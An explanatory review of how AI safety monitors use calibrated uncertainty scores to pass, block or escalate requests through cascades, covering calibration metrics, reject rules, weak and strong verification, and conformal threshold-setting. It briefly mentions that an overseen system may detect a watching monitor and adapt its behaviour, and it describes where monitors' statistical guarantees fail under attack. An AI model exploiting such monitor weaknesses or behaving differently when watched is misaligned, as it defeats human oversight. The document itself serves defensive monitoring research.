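# Uncertainty estimation in deployed AI systems, and its use in active learning and hierarchical monitoring

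## What an uncertainty estimate is and how a safety pipeline uses it

An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to track how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Operators of AI systems want these estimates because it would be too expensive to have an expert, or even a large AI model, look closely at every message that passes through a popular chatbot. If a cheaper check comes with a usable uncertainty estimate, operators can rely on it for the easy cases and save the expert or large model for the rest.

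Suppose a chatbot's operator runs a monitor, which is a model or rule that judges the inputs, outputs or internal states of a deployed AI system. This monitor is small, reads every request and scores it for harm from 0 to 1. A user asks how to open a certain make of lock without the key, and the monitor outputs 0.4. The pipeline can pass the request to the chatbot, block it, or escalate it, which means handing it to a monitor that uses more compute or to a person. It can also send the request to an annotator, whose label is then used in the monitor's next round of training. When an algorithm picks the examples to label, researchers call the procedure active learning.

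The right choice depends on what 0.4 means. If the score is a well-calibrated probability, 40 in 100 requests with that score are harmful, and a pipeline that passes them all is wrong 40% of the time. At a score of 0.01, it would be wrong 1% of the time. Such a score is also an uncertainty estimate, because the closer it is to 0.5, the less reliable either verdict is. But a score between 0 and 1 may not behave like a probability. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left commercial moderation services out of its tests for this reason.

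### Two sources of doubt

Even a sound score of 0.4 can have different causes. Locksmiths and burglars may type the same sentence, and then ten thousand more labelled examples of the same kind would leave the score near 0.4. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the question or label. Or the user may have written in slang that hardly occurred in the monitor's training data, and a few hundred labelled examples of it would push the score towards 0 or 1. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the standard introduction, links the growing interest in this distinction to practical applications and their safety requirements.

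The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems in which a large language model (LLM) carries out tasks, pairs ambiguity with asking the user a clarifying question, and missing knowledge with looking up the fact or deferring. In a safety pipeline, labels are worth collecting where the uncertainty is epistemic but are mostly wasted where it is aleatoric. Escalating to a stronger monitor can reduce the small monitor's epistemic uncertainty, but it cannot settle the lock question unless the stronger monitor also sees something new, such as the user's earlier requests. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds together, notes more generally that measuring additional features reduces supposedly irreducible noise.

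So the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information available, and some researchers think the field relies on it too heavily. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the two terms are used for several different mathematical quantities. The most common formula, which subtracts the average uncertainty of individual models from the uncertainty of their pooled prediction, can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. They prefer to define uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, given one's current beliefs. Under this definition, variance is the right measure when the loss is squared error, and entropy is the right measure when the loss is the negative logarithm of the stated probability. *Position* (2025), a paper on LLM agents, argues that a pair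 of numbers per output cannot capture the uncertainty in a conversation with many turns. The lock request is an example, since one follow-up question might resolve it. The distinction is still useful in a pipeline as a practical test of whether more labels of this kind would change the score.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the value of calibration with a model that reads eye scans. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but a yes-or-no classifier would call both healthy.

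The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that turned out right:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For a harm score, the share of harmful cases replaces accuracy.

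Discrimination, a different property, is how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Ten requests are enough to pull the two properties apart. Four are harmful and six are harmless, and three invented monitors score them. (The last column holds the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, where lower is better.)

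| Monitor | Scores of the 4 harmful requests | Scores of the 6 harmless requests | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.9 each | 0.8 each | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Constant | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Coarse | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 |

The inflated monitor ranks the ten requests perfectly, but a rule that blocks everything above 0.5 would block all of them. The constant monitor is perfectly calibrated on these requests but useless for choosing among them. Inflation is much easier to fix, because moving the threshold to 0.85 removes all of the inflated monitor's errors, while no threshold helps the constant monitor. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing rescaling of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore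 be very well or very badly calibrated.

A pipeline's decision rule determines whether it needs calibrated probabilities or only a good ranking. A team that has time to read the day's 100 most suspicious requests needs only the ranking. A rule such as "escalate everything between 0.2 and 0.8" needs calibrated probabilities, and so does one that weighs the probability of harm against the cost of a review.

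ECE depends on the choice of bins, and the constant monitor gets a perfect score on it. Afrin and Shihab therefore treat it as secondary to the Brier score.

Safety monitors can give accurate verdicts but poor probabilities. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe prompts or responses, on twelve public datasets. Even the best-calibrated had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and the models tended to be overconfident. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful cases caught. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but a developer who publishes only F1 still gives operators no reason to trust a predicted probability of 0.4.

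### Why training sometimes produces calibrated scores

Ordinary training can produce calibrated scores if the penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Suppose again that 40% of requests like the lock question are harmful, and that a monitor must give them all the same score, $v$. Under squared error, the expected penalty is $0.4(1-v)^2+0.6v^2$, which is smallest at $v=0.4$, where it equals 0.24. A score of 0.9 would raise it to 0.49. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value, $0.4(1-v)+0.6v$, keeps falling as $v$ drops to 0, so training on it would push the score to 0 even though 40% of the requests are harmful.

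Cross-entropy, the standard penalty for training classifiers and language models, is also proper. It equals $-\log v$ when the case is harmful and $-\log(1-v)$ when it is not, so it is large for a confident mistake.

A proper penalty alone does not guarantee calibration, because real training never searches over all possible models. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a network is close to calibrated if and only if no simple correction to its outputs would lower its loss by much. For example, if a network outputs 0.7 on a group of cases of which only 60% are positive, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss, and a large network can easily learn that correction. Logistic regression is much more rigid and can fail to be calibrated. They constructed a simple case with two overlapping classes in which the best-fitting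 curve is badly miscalibrated. The argument also concerns loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers was overconfident because the classifiers fitted small training sets almost exactly, so that lower training loss no longer meant lower loss on new data.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the argument to language models. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models (those trained only to predict text) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. This pattern did not hold after later training on preferences or rewards, which does not use a proper scoring rule, or when models reasoned step by step before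 giving a maths answer. Their explanation is that a model can make the easy correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will probably reach.

Both of these problems usually affect a general language model that an operator prompts to judge harm. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1. A more basic problem is that pretraining calibrates a model's predictions of the next word in its training text, not its estimates of the probability that a request breaks an operator's rules. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard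 tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If that pattern also holds for judging harm, a single correction would not fix the scores.

Training a judge's confidence estimates on the judging task itself improves their calibration, at least on similar material. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. For a judge built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ECE on correctness questions was 0.131 when the judge stated its confidence in words and 0.025 with the probe. On one benchmark that the probe had not seen in training, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.077. On another, easier benchmark, it rose from 0.045 to 0.067 because the probe's confidence estimates were too low.

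That last result is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or calibrated on and those it receives in use. A judge is calibrated only for a particular set of inputs. Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on correcting for shift without fresh labels. For any method that uses only old labels and new unlabelled cases, there are two possible situations that the method cannot distinguish, and in one of them its calibration error is at least 0.25. An operator who moves a monitor to new traffic therefore has to get some of that traffic labelled or assume that the relation between score and harm has stayed the same.

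### The Google DeepMind proposal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's research agenda for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives uncertainty estimates a central place in its safety plan. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Even if developers had a reliable way to assess any single action of a very capable system, with other AI systems helping the human overseers, they would not have the resources to apply it to every action in training, let alone in deployment. An AI judge that takes fewer resources to run must therefore assess most actions. In training this judge is often a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, and in deployment it is a monitor.

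A judge that uses little compute will typically be weaker than the system it oversees, so it will meet actions it cannot assess. Shah and colleagues consider this tolerable because the judge can ask for guidance instead of giving a verdict. To ask at the right moments, it needs calibrated uncertainty about what "the most reliable oversight signal available" would conclude. A score of 0.4 should therefore mean that the best available overseer would condemn four in ten of the actions given that score. A judge can meet this standard perfectly and still share all of the overseer's blind spots.

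They remark that calibration "comes for free" when developers train a judge on the target distribution with a proper scoring rule, but that judges derived from general-purpose language models do not get calibration this way. The logistic regression example shows that the model must also be flexible enough for this training to calibrate it.

The plan then uses the estimate in two places. The first is training, where developers look for inputs on which the system might misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The judge provides the training signal on these inputs, or defers to a stronger source, and also helps find the inputs worth using. Active learning guides this search by prioritizing inputs that are uncertain or important. Shah and colleagues caution that standard active-learning algorithms often fail when used to search for adversarial failures, which are the ones a safety team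 most wants to find.

In deployment, the uncertainty estimate helps determine which cases escalate through a cascade, a sequence of monitors in which each stage settles some cases and passes the rest to a more resource-intensive one. The first stage should have high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all harmful cases, because any it misses never reach the better monitors. It may raise many false alarms, which later stages clear up. Escalation also depends on an action's consequences. The plan would let low-consequence actions through with little checking, settle obvious cases quickly, and concentrate effort on actions that are both consequential and hard to judge. A request scored 0.1 that concerns a dangerous pathogen may deserve review before the lock question at 0.4. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a short companion statement, proposes that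 the monitor reject an action or flag it for further review when doubt remains.

Those who proposed the plan acknowledge a central difficulty, which is that calibration has the least support in rare and unfamiliar situations, where monitors matter most because training already covers the common ones. The overseen system may also recognise that a judge is watching and adapt its behaviour, whereas most estimation methods assume that the environment does not change. As systems grow more capable, judges will also face questions that people are unsure how to answer.

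Some kinds of evidence on whether such pipelines work deserve more weight than others. Theory can derive the best use of a calibrated score, but it has to assume the calibration. Controlled experiments measure real monitors against known labels, but the results depend on which data the experimenters chose. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another. Stress tests can expose a failure but can't show that none remain. Reports from live systems cover the traffic that matters, though operators seldom learn which harmful cases every monitor missed. The results of a cost model depend on the error rates entered into it.

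## Theory: when a case should be passed to a more expensive check

Whether to escalate a request depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake is and how expensive the further check is, so even a well-calibrated score is not enough to decide. C. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could either classify an input or decline to.

### The rule for a single case

Chow's rule is to decline to answer whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as high as the loss from declining. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a short proof. The total expected loss is a sum over cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case minimizes the total. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$, a system with two possible answers should decline when their probabilities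 lie between $c$ and $1-c$. At $c=0.2$, this range is 0.2 to 0.8, centred on 0.5, where the system is least sure.

When a monitor in a safety pipeline declines to decide, it escalates the case to a more expensive check. Missed harmful requests and false alarms are rarely equally bad, so suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a call to a perfect check 1. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ for passing the request, $5(1-p)$ for blocking it and 1 for escalating it, whatever $p$ is. Escalating is better than passing when $100p>1$, or $p>0.01$, and better than blocking when $5(1-p)>1$, or $p<0.80$. The operator therefore minimizes expected loss by escalating requests with $p$ between 0.01 and 0.80, passing those below that range and blocking those above it.

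This band is far from centred on 0.5. Without a check, an operator would switch from passing to blocking at $5/105$, or about 0.048, where either verdict has an expected cost of about 4.8. With these costs, a perfect check saves the most at that point, about 3.8 per request, even though the monitor considers the request about 95% likely to be harmless. At 0.5 the operator would block, at an expected cost of 2.5, so the check saves only 1.5.

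The rule depends only on which side of each threshold a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example that, with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. So a monitor for this pipeline needs accurate probabilities only around 0.01 and 0.80. But accuracy around 0.01 is hard to achieve and verify. It takes hundreds of labelled requests to tell a true rate of 0.5% from one of 2%, and both rates fall in the same bin when expected calibration error is computed with ten equal-width bins.

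Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. In the example, a monitor that outputs 0.005 for requests that are harmful 3% of the time would let them through at an expected cost of 3 each, even though a check costs 1. An operator who distrusts the probabilities can instead try pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keep the pair with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods of this type, which are equivalent to Chow's rule in theory but have done better on real datasets.

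Chow also described how errors fall as a system declines more cases. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that when all errors are equally serious, the rate at which they fall per additional declined case equals the threshold. If a system already declines every case with an error probability above 0.3, the next 100 cases it could decline contain about 30 errors. At a threshold of 0.05, the next 100 contain about five, so the first escalations remove the most errors.

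### When the expensive check also makes mistakes

Now let the check miss 10% of harmful requests and falsely flag 10% of harmless ones. Escalating a request costs 1 for the call, plus $0.1\times100p$ for harms the check misses and $0.1\times5(1-p)$ for its false alarms, which comes to $1.5+9.5p$. Setting this equal to the cost of passing and then to the cost of blocking gives a band from about 0.017 to 0.24. In general, if a miss costs $M$, a false alarm $F$ and a call $c$, and the check misses a share $m$ of harms and flags a share $f$ of harmless cases, the two ends of the band are

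$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{c+fF}{(1-m)M+fF},\qquad p_{\text{high}}=\frac{(1-f)F-c}{(1-f)F+mM}.$$

The upper end moves much further than the lower end because the imperfect check sometimes lets a harmful request through and blocking never does. The table gives the expected loss of each option at four scores.

| Probability of harm | Pass | Block | Escalate to a perfect check | Escalate to a check with 10% errors |
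|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.40 | 40.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 5.30 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.05 |

The monitor scores the lock question at 0.40 in both scenarios, so it is equally uncertain in each, but the operator should escalate the question if the perfect check is available and block it outright if only the imperfect one is. The value of escalating depends both on the monitor's uncertainty and on whether the expensive check would do better. If the check missed 70% of harms, $p_{\text{low}}$ would exceed $p_{\text{high}}$, and escalating would not be worthwhile at any score.

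A human reviewer's error rates may depend on the escalation itself. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI, cites a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. An operator who measures reviewers on ordinary cases could therefore underestimate $m$.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

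The formulas above assume that the expensive check has the same error rates at every score. In practice it may be strong on some kinds of request and weak on others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for this situation in a cascade of two classifiers. They count each error as 1 and each call to the large model as $c$. The best rule is to defer an input $x$ to the large model exactly when

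$$\Pr(\text{large model right}\mid x)-\Pr(\text{small model right}\mid x)>c.$$

An operator who has a fixed budget instead of a price per call can use the same rule, because under mild conditions they can choose $c$ to give any desired deferral rate.

Most cascades decide when to defer using only the small model's confidence, which estimates the small model's chance of being right but not the large model's. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this is still optimal if ranking inputs from the lowest to the highest chance that the small model is right also ranks them from the largest to the smallest gain from using the large model. The simplest such case is a large model that is equally accurate on every input. Confidence-based deferral fails when the two rankings differ. For example, the small model might be right on 60% of the inputs in group A and the large model on 95%, while both are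 right on 30% of the inputs in group B. A confidence rule defers group B before group A, although only deferring group A improves accuracy.

They demonstrated three such failures with image classifiers:

- **A specialist.** The large model had trained on every dog picture in a standard dataset but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence rule kept sending it pictures of other things, on which it did badly.
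- **Noisy labels.** The experimenters gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could do better than guess on those classes, so deferring them wasted calls. The lock question has the same structure if the large monitor sees nothing new.
- **Distribution shift.** Some classes had 500 training pictures and others 50, but all were equally common in the test. The large model coped better with the scarce classes, which the small model's confidence did not reflect.

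To do better, a cascade has to predict the gap without calling the large model. Jitkrittum and colleagues ran both models on held-out labelled data and recorded 1 where only the large model was right, −1 where only the small one was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a tiny network to predict this number from the small model's output probabilities. Learned rules of this kind beat confidence in all three settings, but gained little or nothing when both models had been trained on all the data.

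Learned deferral reduces to plain confidence if nothing in the small model's output predicts where the large one will err. It can also overfit. When the specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, one learned rule did well on its training data but failed on new pictures, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. Overfitting would be a severe problem for a safety team, because the informative examples are harmful requests on which two monitors disagree, and few teams have many of those. Other researchers have trained probes on the model's internal activations to predict the value of delegating a case.

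Recent results with language models fit the theory. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) paired a small specialised model, which was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts, with a larger general one that was right on 87.5%. Deferring the specialist's least confident 10% of answers gave 93.4%, but without a confidence interval for the difference, this gain may be chance. Deferring half of the answers gave 87.7%, much worse than no deferral. Choosing perfectly which answers to defer would have given 95.7%, so the larger model was right on some prompts that the specialist got wrong, but low confidence was a poor guide to which ones. In *System Switch* (2026), deferring to a weaker second model never raised a trained model's accuracy, although choosing cases by confidence still beat choosing them at random.

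*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the general principle that a system should defer when labels are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert". A request whose classification depends on a chemical detail the large monitor can assess would qualify, but the lock question would not.

When an agent takes many steps, the timing of escalation also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes escalation as an optimal-stopping problem. Waiting one more step may show whether the agent needs help, but that step might be irreversible, so an uncertainty estimate is useful only if it rises while recovery is still possible. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the idea within a single answer. The method re-estimates a small model's chance of eventual success after each word and switches to a stronger model when that chance gets too low.

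### Weak and strong verification

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem with the same three actions as the safety pipeline. A language model produces a response, and a cheap "weak verifier" gives it a score $w$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. A policy then accepts the response, rejects it, or calls an expensive "strong verifier" and follows its verdict, which is treated as correct. The paper evaluates the policy by the share of incorrect responses it accepts, the share of correct responses it rejects, and how often it calls the strong verifier.

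They first assume that $w$ is calibrated and that the policy incurs a loss of 1 for each call to the strong verifier, plus a penalty for each of the two error rates. For a response with score $w$, the expected loss is then $a(1-w)$ from accepting and $bw$ from rejecting. Here $a$ is the penalty for accepting incorrect responses divided by the fraction of responses that are incorrect, and $b$ is the penalty for rejecting correct responses divided by the fraction that are correct. Calling the strong verifier is the best action when both expected losses are at least 1. The best policy therefore rejects below $1/b$, accepts above $1-1/a$ and calls the strong verifier in between. With $a=100$ and $b=5$, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.99. This is the same band as 0.01 to 0.80 in $p$, the probability that a response is not fine, because $p=1-w$.

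The expected cost of the best policy is

$$V=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\{1,\;a(1-w),\;bw\}\bigr].$$

The formula shows how much an operator loses by using a constant monitor, which is calibrated but cannot tell requests apart. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and the monitor scores them all at 0.1. Every request then falls inside the band, so the operator runs a check each time and $V=1$. Another calibrated monitor gives 90% of requests a probability of 0.005 and the rest 0.955. The operator can pass the low group and block the high one without any checks, and $V$ is about 0.47. Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can safely act on them, and their sharpness determines how many strong checks the operator avoids.

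#### Learning the thresholds during use

Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, drops the calibration assumption. It starts with a guess for each threshold and adjusts both as responses arrive. It always calls the strong verifier between the thresholds. Outside them, it usually accepts or rejects at once, but calls the strong verifier with a small probability $q$. Without these random checks, the algorithm could accept nearly everything without ever measuring how many of the accepted responses were wrong.

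The thresholds move only after a strong check. Suppose the operator wants to accept at most 5% of incorrect responses, with a step size of 0.01 and random checks on 10% of confident cases. If a random check finds an incorrect response above the accept threshold, the threshold rises by $0.01\times0.95/0.1=0.095$. The division by 0.1 corrects for checking only about one in ten such errors. An incorrect response found between the thresholds lowers the accept threshold by $0.01\times0.05=0.0005$. These movements balance when 5% of incorrect responses score above the threshold. The reject threshold follows the mirror-image rule, using correct responses.

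Kiyani and colleagues proved that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, with high probability and whatever the order or origin of the requests. For $N$ responses of the relevant kind, step size $\eta$ and failure probability $\delta$, the margin is

$$\frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{Nq}}+\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{3Nq}.$$

For missed harms, $N$ counts only the harmful cases, so the guarantee is weaker when harm is rare. With $q=0.1$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, a stream containing 10,000 harmful requests has a margin of 9 percentage points. If one request in a thousand is harmful, it takes ten million requests to include that many harmful ones, and the operator must send a tenth of the confidently judged requests to the strong verifier. With 100 harmful requests, the margin exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The algorithm may do much better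 than the worst case in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

#### The experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on competition mathematics problems and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, with GPT-4o-mini writing the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat as the weak verifier. The strong verifier was GPT-4o given the correct answer for mathematics, and a program that checked each move against the solution for Sudoku. Both error rates settled close to their targets. On the mathematics problems, where the target was 5%, they ended between 4.3% and 5.3%.

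In the Sudoku experiment, running the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, while using the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. With 1% error targets, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer than checking every move. With 10% targets, it solved 39.0% with 1.24.

The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. This was because the weak scores were less sharp, meaning closer to 0.5, on hard problems. Their average distance from 0.5 was 0.47 on easy problems but only 0.36 on hard ones, and their AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

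These results support the theory in a favourable setting. Both strong verifiers had the answers, which no safety monitor has, and the model writing the solutions had no reason to deceive the weak verifier. Kiyani and colleagues also note that the policy uses only the weak verifier's score, not the request itself, so its error rates hold on average over all rounds and could be much worse for one kind of request.

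### Setting thresholds before deployment

An operator who wants a guarantee about error rates before deploying a monitor needs a calibration set, a sample of labelled cases not used in training. The simplest approach is to pick the threshold that performs best on this sample, but this doesn't account for sampling error. Two families of methods correct for it.

#### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into sets of plausible labels that contain the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction, which for a harm monitor works as follows:

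1. For each of $n$ calibration cases, compute how badly the monitor did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
2. Choose the share of errors to allow, $\alpha$. Sort the $n$ values from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
3. For a new case, keep every label to which the monitor gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

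Suppose nine calibration cases give the values 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the operator allows a 20% error rate. Since $10\times0.8=8$, $\hat q$ is the eighth value, 0.60, and the monitor keeps any label with a probability of at least $1-0.60=0.40$. A request with a 0.1 probability of harm gets the single label "harmless". The lock question, with a 0.4 probability of harm, gets both labels, which is a natural signal to escalate. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses the size of the label set to decide at each stage of a cascade whether a case moves on.

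The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its value is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among them. It has an 80% chance of ranking in the first eight, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds however bad the monitor is, but a bad monitor will give most requests both labels.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual rate with any one set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives a rate between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

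A more serious problem for a cascade is that the guarantee limits the error rate across all cases, including those that get both labels and so can never be wrong. An operator usually wants a limit on the error rate among the verdicts that the small monitor gives by itself. If the permitted error rate is 20% and half of the requests get both labels, all of the errors can fall on the other half, and 40% of the small monitor's own verdicts may be wrong.

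#### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides such a limit by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Suppose an operator wants at most 5% errors among the cases the small monitor doesn't pass on, and accepts a 10% chance of missing that target because the calibration sample is unrepresentative. The table gives invented results for three confidence thresholds.

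| Minimum confidence to settle a case | Cases settled | Errors | Observed error rate | Chance of so few errors if the true rate were 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.037 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 0.261 |

The last column gives a p-value from the binomial distribution. A small p-value is evidence that the true error rate is below 5%. The observed rate of 4% at a threshold of 0.90 is only weak evidence of this, because a monitor with a true rate of 5% would have an observed rate this low about a quarter of the time.

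Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one that is too loose will pass by chance, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each p-value must be below 0.033, and none passes. Fixed-sequence testing instead goes through the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, starting with the strictest, and tests each at the full 10% until one fails. Here 0.99 and 0.95 pass and 0.90 fails, so the operator can use 0.95 and settle twice as many cases as at 0.99. No further correction is needed because a false approval can occur only if the first threshold that is too loose passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

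Unlike basic conformal methods, Learn-then-Test works even if raising the threshold sometimes increases the error rate and sometimes decreases it. It can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on misses and another on false alarms, by approving a pair of thresholds only if the pair passes the test for each limit.

### A cascade of judges with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing to a cascade of language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise a more expensive judge takes over, and if the last judge is not confident enough either, the cascade abstains. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that the verdicts agree with the human majority at least as often as the user requires.

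They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases that the cheaper judges left undecided, since those are the cases it will receive. They also divide the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the judges. If every judge meets the target on its own share of the cases, the cascade meets it overall.

Any confidence score gives a valid guarantee, but a poor one makes the cascade abstain too often. The judges' own probabilities were badly overconfident, so Jung and colleagues developed "simulated annotators", a method in which they prompt a judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the probabilities. On one dataset this cut the expected calibration error of GPT-4-turbo from 0.217 to 0.095 and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B from 0.374 to 0.075.

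They then required 85% agreement on real chatbot conversations, over 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade met the target in 91.0% of splits, gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases and used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of those verdicts. Setting GPT-4-turbo's threshold to 0.85, as if its probabilities were calibrated, met the target in 0.1% of splits. Choosing the threshold by its observed error on the calibration set, without a statistical test, met it in 54.4%, so the statistical correction was needed even with 500 calibration cases.

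The savings depend on the settings. With five simulated annotators per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one annotator per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much and still covered 60.9% of cases. These figures exclude the cost of handling the cases on which the cascade abstains. Unlike a chatbot comparison, which can go without a verdict, a safety pipeline has to pass or block each of these requests. Human annotators also agreed with each other less on the abstained cases (81.5%, against 90.2% on the cases the cascade judged), so part of the uncertainty was aleatoric, and an even larger judge might not have resolved it.

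### What the guarantees assume

Researchers call several of these methods "distribution-free" because they work whatever distribution the data follow, but most still require calibration and deployment cases to come from the same distribution.

| Method | Promise | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-derived bands, including the two-threshold optimum | Lowest expected cost | Scores are calibrated on deployment traffic |
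| Selective Strong Verification | Both error rates stay near their targets | None about the traffic, but random strong checks must continue and their verdicts count as the truth |
| Split conformal prediction | The set contains the true label at the chosen rate, on average | Calibration and deployment data are alike |
| Weighted conformal prediction | The same | The mix of inputs may change in a known way, but the relation between input and label may not |
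| Learn-then-Test and the cascade of judges | The error rate stays below a limit, with a chosen probability | Calibration and deployment data are alike |

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. It assumes that similar requests are still harmful as often as before, which Afrin and Shihab showed cannot be checked from unlabelled cases. Jung and colleagues tested their cascade under a mild shift by calibrating it on texts from some chatbots and using it on texts from others. It still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. Attackers who look for a monitor's weak points cause a much larger shift, and guarantees that need new data to resemble the calibration data do not cover it.

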